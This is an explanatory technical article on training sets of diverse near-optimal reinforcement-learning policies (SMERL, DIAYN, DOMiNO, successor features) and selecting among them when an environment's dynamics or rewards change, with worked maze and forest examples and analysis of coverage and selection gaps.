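# Learning Diverse Policies and Selecting Among Them for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Changed Environments

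## The problem and the proposed remedy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or plays a video game, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers usually train the agent in one environment, often a simulation, and then use it in a slightly different one, where the learned behaviour often fails. One proposed remedy is to train the agent to do the same task in several different ways, then pick one that still works once the environment has changed. This remedy can fail because none of the learned behaviours works after the change, or because the selection procedure misses one that does.

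### Environments, policies and returns

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, used a small maze that has all of these parts. The states are the open cells of a 6-by-9 grid, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent one cell, or leaves it in place if a barrier or the edge is in the way. Entering the goal cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Each trial begins in the same cell.

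A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. In the maze it amounts to an arrow in every open cell. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counted for less:

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over whatever is random. With γ = 0.95, a route that reaches the goal on its tenth step has a return of 0.95⁹, about 0.63, and one that reaches it on its fifteenth step has a return of about 0.49. The policy with the highest return therefore takes the shortest route.

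When an agent trains in one environment, all its experience comes from a single MDP. In a maze, for example, the barriers stay in the same cells in every trial. Ordinary training produces a single policy from that experience, which is then deployed. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research also tests the policy in the same environment it was trained in. A high score on such a test is no evidence of how the policy would perform if one barrier were moved.

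### Why the best policy in training can fail

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of crossing a forest that has several paths. A standard algorithm may learn only the shortest path, while a person who explores the forest also remembers slower paths that reach the far side. If the shortest path becomes impassable, the person takes another, but the trained policy keeps heading for the obstruction. The policy was optimal in training, but maximizing return did not require the algorithm to keep the slower paths once it had found a faster one.

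Sutton ran an early version of this test with three learning systems. After 1,000 time steps, he closed the short path through a maze and opened a longer one while the systems continued to learn. One earned almost no further reward. The other two found the new route reliably, but only after about 800 steps. An agent that already knew a second route could have skipped most of that delay, but it could not have learned the longer route in Sutton's maze beforehand because that path was closed during the first phase. The proposed remedy relies on alternatives existing from the start, as they do in the forest.

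Besides blocked routes, policies can also fail when a cue they rely on disappears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on Atari games altered in ways that mostly made them easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and trained agents use the paddle's position to estimate where the ball is. Freezing the paddle during the ball's approach removes that cue. Across 15 altered games, agents trained with IMPALA, the most resilient of the pixel-based algorithms tested, lost more than half of their performance on 10, while human players improved on 13. A collection of policies would help in the Pong example only if at least one of them tracked the ball itself instead of relying on the paddle.

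The problem persists in larger models. *RoboAda* (2026) attempts to recover the success that frozen robot policies lose under physical changes they cannot observe, and the policies it tests include one with 7 billion parameters.

### Kinds of change

A change can affect different parts of the MDP. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) separate these parts and alter each one alone in a grid world. The table pairs their alterations with Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car.

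| What changes | Meaning | Self-driving car | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The same action in the same state leads somewhere else | A different road surface | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Reward | The same step earns a different reward | A different journey to complete | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and reaching the target earns 1 instead of 10 |
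| Observations | The same state looks different to the agent | Different weather or light | The agent's view is off by one cell in each direction |
| Starting state | Episodes begin elsewhere | A different location | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |

"Environment shift" here means a difference in dynamics, reward or observations between training and deployment. A new starting state is less serious in principle, because the rules of the environment stay the same and a policy that is optimal in every state remains optimal. In practice it can still cause failure, because training may have rarely visited the states around the new start. Wibowo and colleagues add a fifth kind of change, in how hardware or software carries out the policy, such as coarser rounding of the numbers used to choose each action, but this is a change in the agent rather than the environment.

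How much return a policy loses depends heavily on the kind of shift, so a claim of robustness should specify the shifts it is based on. Wibowo and colleagues collect benchmark results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, under the common training algorithm PPO. The trained policy had a return of 5,751 without noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut the return to 901. Adding noise of the same standard deviation to the actions, which they count as a change in dynamics, cut it to 3,790. Equal noise levels may not be equally severe disturbances, so these results do not establish which kind of shift is worse in general.

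A perturbation is a specific, measurable shift in an experiment. Kumar and colleagues used obstacles of varying height, forces of varying strength on a joint, and motor failures of varying length. In their formal problem, only the dynamics and the reward can change, so it does not cover changes in observations, such as those from a camera that has slipped out of place.

### Learning a set, then selecting from it

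The proposal has two stages. During training, the algorithm learns a policy set: a collection of policies that all do the task but do it differently. Each policy in the set is a skill. Often one neural network holds them all, and an extra input, z, determines which skill it carries out. After the environment has changed, a selection rule picks one skill for use. Kumar and colleagues write the aim of the training stage as

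max over Π of [ min over M′ of ( max over π in Π of R(π, M′) ) ]

where Π is a policy set, M′ is one of the possible changed environments and R(π, M′) is the return of policy π there. The innermost term takes the best skill for a given changed environment. The middle term finds the environment in which even that best skill does worst, and the outer term looks for the set that makes this worst case as good as possible. The formula takes perfect selection for granted: it credits the set with its best skill, whether or not anyone could tell which skill that is.

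How much the selection rule can learn about the change depends on whether the agent gets trial episodes after the shift. In zero-shot use it gets none. Kirk and colleagues' strict definition of the term rules out training in the test environments and having data from them in advance, although a policy with memory may still adjust within an episode. In few-shot selection the agent first gets a small number of trial episodes in the changed environment. Kumar and colleagues allow k episodes, after which the procedure must choose one policy, which they judge by its expected return. In their experiments they ran each of five skills once and kept the one with the highest return, without changing any of the network's parameters. These trials still require additional interaction with the target environment. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review that grades methods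 by how demanding adaptation is, places such interaction in its most demanding class, together with fine-tuning.

Selecting the skill that did best in training, the obvious choice when there are no trials, can go badly wrong. In one of Kumar and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, the skill with the best return in the undisturbed environment fell from −72.3 to −424.1 under a force of magnitude 300, the second-worst result of the five skills. A skill that had been slightly worse without the force, at −86.3, did best under it, with −222.7.

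### The coverage gap and the selection gap

Three quantities help identify the source of a loss. Each is a true expected return in the changed environment, which the result of a single trial may misrepresent by chance.

- A is the best return achievable after the shift by any policy of the kind under consideration.
- B, the best-in-set return, is the return of the best policy in the set.
- S, the selected return, is the return of the policy that the selection rule picks.

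The coverage gap is A − B, the loss from what the set lacks. The selection gap is B − S, the loss from picking the wrong member. The total shortfall is their sum:

A − S = (A − B) + (B − S)

Suppose an agent has learned three paths through the forest, and a fallen tree now blocks the shortest. The short path has a return of 0, the river path 70 and the ridge path 85. A detour that the agent never learned would give 90. If the selection rule picks the river path, the coverage gap is 90 − 85 = 5, the selection gap is 85 − 70 = 15, and the total shortfall is 20. If the set lacked the ridge path, the rule would still pick the river path and the shortfall would still be 20, but all of it would be coverage gap. More trials could have helped the rule find the ridge path, but without that path in the set, only different training would help.

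Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, prove a guarantee that separates the same two gaps. They call the policy set a committee and define its value on a task as the value of its best member. Suppose that, for all but a fraction δ of tasks, some member comes within ε of the best achievable return. Then, under mild conditions and with enough trial episodes for each member, the member with the highest average trial return comes within ε + β of the best achievable return, with probability at least 1 − δ − α. Here ε accounts for the coverage gap, β accounts for the selection gap, δ is the chance of meeting a task that the committee does not cover, and α is the chance that the trial results are misleading.

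Skills that looked varied in training can still leave a coverage gap. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) identifies one cause as the skills' dependence on details such as absolute position or the visual background. When those details change, the same input z no longer produces reliable behaviour. Every skill in a set can have this weakness, even if the skills take different routes.

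### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" to mean three things. A robust policy is a single policy that performs well under many shifts. A robust set contains, for each shift in some range, at least one policy that works, though it may be a different one each time. A robust procedure finds such a policy within the available number of trials.

An example from Ge and colleagues shows the difference between a robust policy and a robust set. A robot must run at a target speed of 10, 12, 20, 22 or 100, and succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. A policy with one fixed speed can meet at most two of the targets, for instance by running at 11. Three policies, with speeds of 11, 21 and 100, meet all five. The set does better because no single speed suits every target. If one policy were best in every environment, adding a second would not help.

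Most members of a robust set may fail after any given shift. *AutoQD* (2025), which tests populations of policies under changed body mass, states explicitly that only some of the policies need to hold up much better than the rest. A robust set therefore does not guarantee a robust procedure. In the running example, the set always contains a speed that works, but a rule that picks among the three speeds at random misses the target two times out of three.

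### Where the idea came from

In reinforcement learning, the idea of learning diverse policies grew out of skill discovery, in which an algorithm rewards an agent for behaving in distinguishable ways but gives it no task. Skills learned this way only occasionally solve a task set later. Kumar and colleagues combined the search for variety with a task reward in their method SMERL, and DOMiNO later combined variety with near-optimal return in a similar way.

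Researchers in evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot behaviours by variation and selection, had used a similar design earlier. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps the best behaviour it finds of each kind, to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. When they damaged the real robot, a standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. Using the map, the robot typically needed about eight physical trials to find a gait that moved it at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. Because the standard gait was designed for an intact robot, the comparison shows that the robot can recover from damage, but not how a single policy trained for robustness would have performed.

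The approach assumes that some behaviours that work well on the intact robot also work on the damaged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that this holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs. When Cully and colleagues removed one of a robot's middle legs, the gaits that still worked included those that had used that leg least.

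## Deciding which environment changes a set of policies can cover

No set of policies can cover every change, because some changes make the task impossible for any policy. Kumar and colleagues define a range of changes and argue that a sufficiently large and diverse set covers that whole range. They start from the max-min-max objective given above, which measures a set by how well its best policy performs in the worst test environment.

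### The best set depends on the range of changes

Suppose a forest has three routes. Route A takes 10 steps, B takes 11 and C takes 14. Each step costs 1, so the returns are −10, −11 and −14. An agent that meets a fallen tree stays stuck until the episode ends at 50 steps, for a return of −50. If there is room for only two skills, the best-in-set returns are:

| Policy set | No fallen trees | Tree on A | Tree on B | Trees on A and B |
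|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 | −11 | −10 | −50 |
| A and C | −10 | −14 | −10 | −14 |
| B and C | −11 | −11 | −14 | −14 |

If a tree can fall on A or on B but not on both, the worst-case return is −11 for the set of A and B and −14 for either set with C, so the objective favours A and B. If trees can fall on both, the worst case for A and B drops to −50, and either set with C is better. If trees can fall on all three routes, every set has a worst case of −50 and the objective cannot rank them. The objective is therefore useful only once someone has fixed the range of test environments.

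### Two conditions on a changed environment

Kumar and colleagues fix the range with a tolerance, ε. Let M be the training environment, M′ a changed environment, and π\*(M) and π\*(M′) the best policies in each. M′ belongs to the environment robustness set, Env(ε), if it meets two conditions:

1. **Near-optimality.** The best policy for M′ is within ε of optimal in training: R(π\*(M), M) − R(π\*(M′), M) ≤ ε.
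2. **Same trajectories.** The best policy for M′ produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, in M and in M′.

With ε = 2, the conditions sort changes to the forest like this:

| Change | New best route | Its loss in training | Same trajectories? | In Env(2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree falls on A | B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A toll of 3 applies on A | B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
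| Trees fall on A and B | C | 4 | Yes | No |
| Ice makes every step slide further | A | 0 | No | No |
| A gap opens in a thicket, giving a 6-step route | The new route | 40 | No | No |

A tree on A changes what happens to an agent on A, but it doesn't break the second condition, which applies only to the new best policy. Ice on A alone would also meet the condition if it made B the best route. Ice everywhere breaks the condition even though A remains the best route. The toll meets the condition, as does any change to the reward alone, because trajectories contain only states and actions.

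A set of policies can still work after a change outside Env(ε). On mild ice, the skill for route A may still get the agent across the forest with a slightly lower return. When the 6-step route opens, the old skills work as well as before, and the only loss is a coverage gap of 4. The theory applies only to changes in Env(ε), so it can't be used to tell how well the set will handle other changes.

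Raising ε to 4 would extend the range to include the case of two fallen trees, but also every other way of taking up to four extra steps. The set would then need many more skills to cover it.

The definition must also limit how far rewards can change. In a task of fixed length, subtracting 1,000 from every reward does not change the best policy or its trajectories, so the changed environment stays in Env(ε), but every policy's return falls. Because the amount subtracted can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case return has no lower bound for any set of policies.

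Kumar and colleagues expect the conditions to hold when a change is local, such as a few new obstacles, and another near-optimal path exists. They also say that small forces on a robot's joint meet both conditions. That is doubtful if "same trajectories" means exactly the same, since even a slight push normally alters the joint's next position. Their experiments with forces and motor failures provide evidence about how well the method works, but don't cleanly test the theory.

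### From changed environments to near-optimal policies

The agent trains only in M, so it cannot practise in the environments of Env(ε). Kumar and colleagues use four propositions to turn the problem into one about policies in M. They define a policy robustness set, Pol(ε), which contains every deterministic policy whose return in M is within ε of the best. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. If policies that follow the same route are counted as one, Pol(2) in the forest consists of A and B.

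**Proposition 1.** If M′ is in Env(ε), then π\*(M′) is in Pol(ε). This follows from the near-optimality condition. An agent that has learned every policy in Pol(ε) therefore has the best policy for every environment in Env(ε).

**Proposition 2.** For every policy π in Pol(ε), there is an environment M′ in Env(ε) for which π is the best policy. Removing any of these near-optimal policies would therefore leave some environment in Env(ε) without its best policy.

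**Proposition 3.** When the test environments are those of Env(ε), the max-min-max objective has the same solution as

max over Π of [ min over π̂ in Pol(ε) of ( max over π in Π of E[log p(τ | π)] ) ]

where τ is a trajectory produced by π̂, and p(τ | π) is the probability that skill π would produce it. The new objective asks for a set in which some skill imitates each near-optimal policy closely. Imitation in M is enough because of the same-trajectory condition: a skill that reproduces the behaviour of π\*(M′) in training also reproduces it in M′, and so earns the best return there.

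**Proposition 4.** With enough skills, solving that problem is equivalent to the following one:

maximize I(τ; z) subject to R(π_z, M) ≥ R(π\*(M), M) − ε for every z

Here π_z is the skill selected by input z, and I(τ; z) is the mutual information between trajectories and skills, which measures how much information a trajectory gives about the skill that produced it. For two equally likely skills, it is 1 bit if they always take different routes and 0 if they always take the same one. The SMERL training algorithm is a practical approximation to this last problem.

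The proof of Proposition 4 uses the identity I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ | z), where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If each skill always produces a single trajectory, then H(τ | z) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(τ), which is largest when the skills spread as evenly as possible over the available trajectories. If there are at least as many skills as near-optimal policies, an even spread includes them all, and the coverage gap is zero throughout Env(ε).

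### A gap in the proof of Proposition 2

To make a chosen policy π optimal, Kumar and colleagues multiply the transition probabilities by π/π′, where π′ is an optimal policy in training. If both policies are deterministic and choose different actions in some state, this ratio is 0 for the action π′ chooses and requires division by 0 for the action π chooses, so the result is not a valid transition rule. They also never show that π produces the same trajectories under the new dynamics as under the old. The proof therefore does not establish the second condition for membership in Env(ε).

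The proposition is still true, because Env(ε) allows the reward to change and a simpler construction works. The new environment keeps the dynamics of M and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that π would take, and 0 otherwise. Then π is the best policy in it. Its trajectories are the same as in M because the dynamics are the same, and its loss in training is at most ε because it came from Pol(ε).

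Walls can have the same effect for a shortest route through a maze if they fill every cell that is not on the route. Env(ε) therefore includes environments that block every route except one, as well as those with a single fallen tree. This is why the theory requires so many skills.

### How many skills the guarantee requires

Proposition 4 requires at least as many skills as there are policies in Pol(ε). In an open 5-by-5 grid, a shortest path between opposite corners has four moves right and four moves down in any order, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 paths. If each step reduces the return by 1 and ε = 2, the 224 ten-step paths that never revisit a cell also count, for a total of 294. In a 10-by-10 grid, there are 48,620 shortest paths alone.

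These figures count routes. There are even more policies, because a policy specifies an action in every cell, including those the agent never visits. Each eight-step route in the small grid leaves 16 cells unvisited, and with four possible actions in each, 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) policies follow that route. They behave identically from the starting corner, so one skill per route is enough in practice.

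The guarantee does not apply to the robot experiments, because the propositions cover only discrete states and actions and the robots had continuous ones. Continuous states and actions also normally allow infinitely many near-optimal policies, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained five skills.

With fewer skills than the required number, the theory does not rank one set above another. With five skills in the 5-by-5 grid, Env(0) still contains a maze in which only a sixth route is open, so every set of five fails in the worst case. Mutual information over whole trajectories does not distinguish these sets either, because any five equally likely skills with different routes give log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, even if the routes differ by a single cell. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which policies are better to include when there are too few skills requires a measure of distance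 between trajectories.

The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics. On slippery ground, a single skill produces many trajectories, so H(τ | z) is no longer zero and the mutual information between trajectories and skills no longer equals the trajectory entropy.

A small set can still cover a narrower range of changes. If an obstacle can occupy any one cell of the grid except the start and goal corners, two skills are enough. One goes right along the top edge and then down, and the other goes down the left edge and then right. They share only the start and the goal, so no single obstacle can block both. Five skills may well handle the obstacles a robot is likely to meet, but justifying that claim requires some knowledge of those obstacles.

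None of the four propositions accounts for the episodes needed to find the right policy. An agent that tries each of 70 skills once needs 70 episodes in the changed environment. If it has only five, it may never try the skill that works. Adding skills can therefore close the coverage gap while widening the selection gap.

### Reward changes with a known form

The objective becomes much easier to handle when only the reward changes. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which kind of item the agent has just collected. A policy's successor features, ψ(π), are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average. Its return under weights w is then the product w · ψ(π), up to a constant factor, and the objective is

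max over Π of [ min over w of ( max over π in Π of w · ψ(π) ) ]

where w has length at most 1. Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time. It starts with a policy trained for a random reward, computes the weights under which the current set does worst, trains a new policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the new policy does no better under those weights than the set already did.

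Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly improves the worst case. If the algorithm solves every step exactly, it stops only when no policy does better under the worst weights, so no other set can have a better worst case. The procedure thus determines how many skills are enough for this objective, which Kumar and colleagues leave open. In a test on 500 random rewards, it needed 4 policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler ways of choosing the training rewards needed 7 and 9.

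Selection takes almost no computation and no trial episodes in this setting. Once the agent knows the new weights, it multiplies them by each policy's stored successor features and picks the policy with the largest result. This works only because the dynamics stay the same. After a tree falls on route A, the stored features for A describe a trip the agent can no longer make.

Even here, choosing better policies can improve the worst case only up to a limit. Suppose exactly one of d features is active at each step, so every policy's successor features add up to 1. If every feature has weight −1/√d, then every policy has value −1/√d. No set of policies can therefore raise the worst case above this value, which is about −0.45 for d = 5.

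### Limits on what mutual information can find

Many methods for learning diverse skills maximize mutual information between skills and individual states, because whole trajectories are hard to handle. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves limits on the skills that this approach can produce. It studies agents that train without a task reward and are then given a task whose reward was unknown in advance.

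The argument represents each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counted for less. Any weighted average of two possible distributions is also possible, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose which policy to follow. The possible distributions therefore form a convex shape with flat faces, called a polytope. When the reward depends only on the state, the return is a linear function on this shape, so for every such reward, some optimal policy has its distribution at a corner.

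The mutual information between states and skills equals the average divergence of each skill's state distribution from the mean of those distributions. Maximizing it pushes the skills to corners of the set of achievable state distributions, and every skill that remains in use has the same divergence from the mean. This condition gives one equation per skill. With |S| states, the unknowns are the mean's |S| − 1 free coordinates and the shared divergence, so at most |S| distinct skills can satisfy the equations, unless an unusual symmetry gives extra corners the same divergence.

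The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With 3 states and 4 actions, there are up to 64 corners but at most 3 distinct skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that picking the highest-scoring skill will give suboptimal results for many rewards. A set trained this way can therefore leave some environment changes uncovered, and adding more skills does not help because the extra ones duplicate those already in the set.

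The near-optimality threshold does not remove this limit on the number of skills. For a reward that depends on the state, the threshold removes the part of the polytope where the return is too low, and the same counting argument applies to the rest. In the 5-by-5 grid, the limit is 25 skills, fewer than the 70 shortest paths. Proposition 4 avoids the limit because it uses whole trajectories, but SMERL's training reward depends on guessing the skill from individual states, as do the methods that Eysenbach and colleagues study.

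Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for adapting to the worst possible reward, when the penalty combines lost return with the distance moved from that starting point. The result assumes an idealized learner that can move directly from one state distribution to another. It offers little support for few-shot selection, because selection does not adapt the chosen skill.

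Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, analyse a closer case, in which learning starts from the nearest skill. They measure the worst-case cost of adaptation as

max over r of [ min over z of D(p_z, p_r) ]

where p_z is the state distribution of skill z, p_r is the best distribution for reward r, and D is the divergence between them. This has the same form as a worst-case coverage gap, with distance in place of lost return. They show that maximum mutual information does not guarantee a well-spread set. In one of their examples, two sets of three skills both reach the maximum, but two of the skills in one set are nearly the same.

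Yang and colleagues also give a procedure that finds every corner. Each round adds the skill farthest from all mixtures of those already found, using Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are. The procedure needs one round per corner, and the 5-by-5 grid with four actions has at most 4²⁵ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Covering all reward changes is therefore possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical.

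These geometric results all assume fixed dynamics. A fallen tree changes the dynamics and therefore the polytope, and a skill that was at a corner may then have a quite different state distribution.

### What diverse skills reveal about the environment

Covering all the best policies may take an enormous number of skills, but learning the variables that describe the environment may take far fewer. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study a method called contrastive successor features. Each skill is a direction z, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction within a space of learned features φ:

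reward = (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z

where o and o′ are successive observations, such as camera images. The authors prove that, under certain conditions, φ(o) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. The learned features then match the true state variables, such as position and orientation, up to a linear transformation. This property is called identifiability.

The conditions are demanding. The skill directions must span the whole feature space, an ideal observer must be able to tell from each change of state which skill caused it, the changes must follow a particular distribution around each skill's direction, and training must reach the global optimum. But the number of skills needed to span the space depends on its dimension, not on the number of near-optimal policies. In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training with too small a fixed set of skills recovered the state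 less well and explored less of the state space.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove that purely random behaviour does not count as diversity. If every skill chooses its actions uniformly at random, the agent may do many different things, but z does not influence any of them. All the skills are then the same policy, so selecting among them makes no difference.

The result is most clearly useful for robustness when the reward changes. If a new reward is linear in the true state and A is invertible, the reward is also linear in the learned features, as Zahavy and colleagues assume. Skills can still do well on new tasks when the features don't capture the state linearly, as Reizinger and colleagues found when they gave Ant fewer feature dimensions than the state has. The theorem also concerns only a single environment. After a change in friction, the features might still describe the robot's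 position correctly, but the actions that once moved it in direction z might send it somewhere else.

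## Training a small set of different, near-optimal policies

Running an ordinary training algorithm several times rarely produces a diverse set of policies, because most runs find the same few behaviours. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalie in an ice hockey video game. In 20 runs with different random seeds, it learned only two ways of scoring, a snapshot from the left (9 runs) and a backhand from the right (11 runs). To get more variety, an algorithm has to reward each policy for differing from the others without letting that reward ruin performance on the task.

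### DIAYN: a reward for being distinguishable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the diversity reward that SMERL later adopted. Their method, DIAYN, picks a skill number z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Alongside the shared policy network, a second network called the discriminator takes a state and outputs q(z | s), an estimate of the probability that skill z produced it. At each step the agent earns

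r̃ = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking skill z in the first place.

With five equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.2 and its natural logarithm is −1.61. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11 + 1.61 = 1.50. If it gives the correct skill a probability of only 0.3, the reward is −1.20 + 1.61 = 0.41. At 0.2, which is no better than guessing, the reward is zero. As the two networks train together, the discriminator gets better at recognising skills, and the policy moves towards states that make them easier to recognise.

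The term log p(z) is the same for every skill here, but without it the reward could never be positive, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible, for example by falling over.

The formula does not depend on the task. In the forest, five skills that each walked to a different tree and stopped would earn close to the maximum of 1.61 at nearly every step, although none would reach the far side. When Eysenbach, Gupta and their co-authors trained HalfCheetah this way, some skills ran forwards or backwards, while others did flips or fell over.

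Like mutual information in general, the reward gives little incentive to make skills very different, since a skill that the discriminator identifies with a confidence of 0.9 already earns 93% of the maximum. To counter this, Eysenbach and colleagues also reward random actions, because a skill that moves randomly must stay well away from the others to remain recognisable.

### SMERL: diversity only above a threshold

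SMERL combines DIAYN's reward with the task reward, but pays the diversity part only in episodes that go well enough. Kumar and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Train a baseline policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages some randomness in the agent's actions. Use its return, R_SAC, as an estimate of the best possible return.
2. At the start of each new episode, pick a skill z at random and keep it throughout.
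3. Run the episode and add up the task rewards to get its return, R.
4. Give each step in the episode the reward r + α · 1[R ≥ R_SAC − ε] · r̃, where r is the task reward and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the policy to earn more of this reward and the discriminator to recognise z better, then return to step 2.

In the robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues used five skills, α = 10 and an ε of one tenth of the baseline return. If the baseline return is 900, the near-optimality threshold is 810. An episode with a return of 850 earns a bonus of 10 × 1.50 = 15 at every step where the discriminator's confidence is 0.9. An episode with a return of 800 earns no bonus, so a skill trains on the task reward alone until its return reaches 810.

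When returns are negative, ε should be set as a fraction of their absolute value. This applies to HalfCheetah-Goal, where the reward is minus the distance to a goal. With a baseline return of −80 and a fraction of 0.1, ε should be 8, for a threshold of −88. Keeping the minus sign would make ε −8 and the threshold −72, which is higher than the baseline return.

The threshold switches the diversity bonus on and off, but doesn't guarantee that the finished skills are near-optimal. The five HalfCheetah-Goal skills had training returns of −72.3, −77.0, −86.3, −87.2 and −133.1. If the baseline did as well as the best skill, the threshold was about −79.5, and three of the five skills fell below it. Above the threshold, the agent has a strong incentive to sacrifice task reward for diversity, because the bonus can reach 16.1 per step, while the best skill's return was about −0.14 per step over an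 episode of up to 500 steps.

SMERL replaces the theory's mutual information between skills and whole trajectories with the sum of the mutual information between skills and individual states. Kumar and colleagues call this sum a lower bound on the trajectory version, but it can be far larger. With five skills, a trajectory can provide at most 1.61 nats of information about the skill z, whereas the sum over 500 fully revealing states would be 805. The average over states is a valid lower bound, and in episodes of fixed length the same policies maximise the average and the sum, so the mistake does not undermine the algorithm.

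Because SMERL computes its diversity reward from individual states rather than whole trajectories, it favours routes that separate early. Two forest routes that share a long first stretch earn almost no diversity reward on that stretch, even if they later separate completely. A reward based on whole trajectories would treat them as fully distinct.

### DOMiNO: distance between average behaviours

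*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) replaces the discriminator with a measure of distance. It starts from a policy's occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. For a robot this would be an enormous table, so DOMiNO summarises it with features φ(s, a), such as joint positions and velocities. The average of these features over a policy's behaviour is its vector of expected features, ψ.

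The algorithm looks for n policies that solve

maximize ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² subject to R(πᵢ) ≥ ρR\* for every i

where R\* is the best possible return and ρ is the fraction of it that each policy must reach. The objective adds up the squared distance from each skill to its nearest neighbour. Differentiating it gives a reward that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use:

r_d = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

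where j is the nearest neighbour of skill i. This is the repulsive reward.

Suppose two features record whether the left and right feet are touching the ground. Skill 1 has expected features (0.8, 0.2), and its nearest neighbour has (0.5, 0.6). The difference is (0.3, −0.4). A step with only the left foot down earns skill 1 a reward of 0.3, a step with only the right foot down earns −0.4, and a step with both down earns −0.1. Skill 1 therefore learns to rely even more on its left foot.

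Unlike DIAYN's reward, this one does not level off as the skills become more different. To set a target for the distance, Zahavy and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target. They call this the Van der Waals reward, after a force between molecules that repels at short range and attracts at longer range. In the example, ℓ is 0.5. With a target of 1, the factor is 0.875, and the skills keep moving apart. With a target of 0.5, the factor is zero, so only the task reward remains. With a target of 0.4, the factor is about −0.95, which pulls the skills closer together.

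A Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself to enforce a constraint, balances diversity against the task. Each skill has its own weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and its total reward is

wᵢ · (task reward) + (1 − wᵢ) · r_d

DOMiNO trains the first skill on the task reward alone and estimates R\* with a running average of that skill's return, so it needs no separate baseline. If the first skill averages 950 and ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 855. The weight on the task gradually rises for a skill averaging 800, because it is below the threshold, and falls for one averaging 900, which gives diversity more influence on its training.

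The mathematical guarantees for this approach apply only to convex problems, and making policies differ from one another is not a convex problem, so the evidence that the constraint holds is experimental. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand up, the policies reached roughly the return required by ρ, regardless of the size of the set.

### Tuning the balance

The simplest alternative is to add the two rewards with fixed weights that sum to 1. Suppose a skill can do the task, for a return of 1 and a diversity of 0, ignore it, for a return of 0 and a diversity of 1, or choose randomly between the two at the start of each episode. To get the most diversity with an average return of at least 0.9, it should do the task 90% of the time. But if the task reward has a weight above 0.5, the skill scores best by always doing the task, and if the weight is below 0.5, by always ignoring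 it. At exactly 0.5, all the mixtures score the same, so no fixed weight makes the 90% mixture the single best choice.

Zahavy and colleagues found similar jumps when they compared the methods on the standing task with ten policies. As they varied the fixed weight, the set switched abruptly from high diversity with poor returns to high returns with little diversity. With DOMiNO, changing ρ moved the set smoothly along the best available combinations of return and diversity. SMERL could reach some of the same combinations, but only with a suitable diversity weight. The best weight for ten policies produced no diversity at any other set size they tried.

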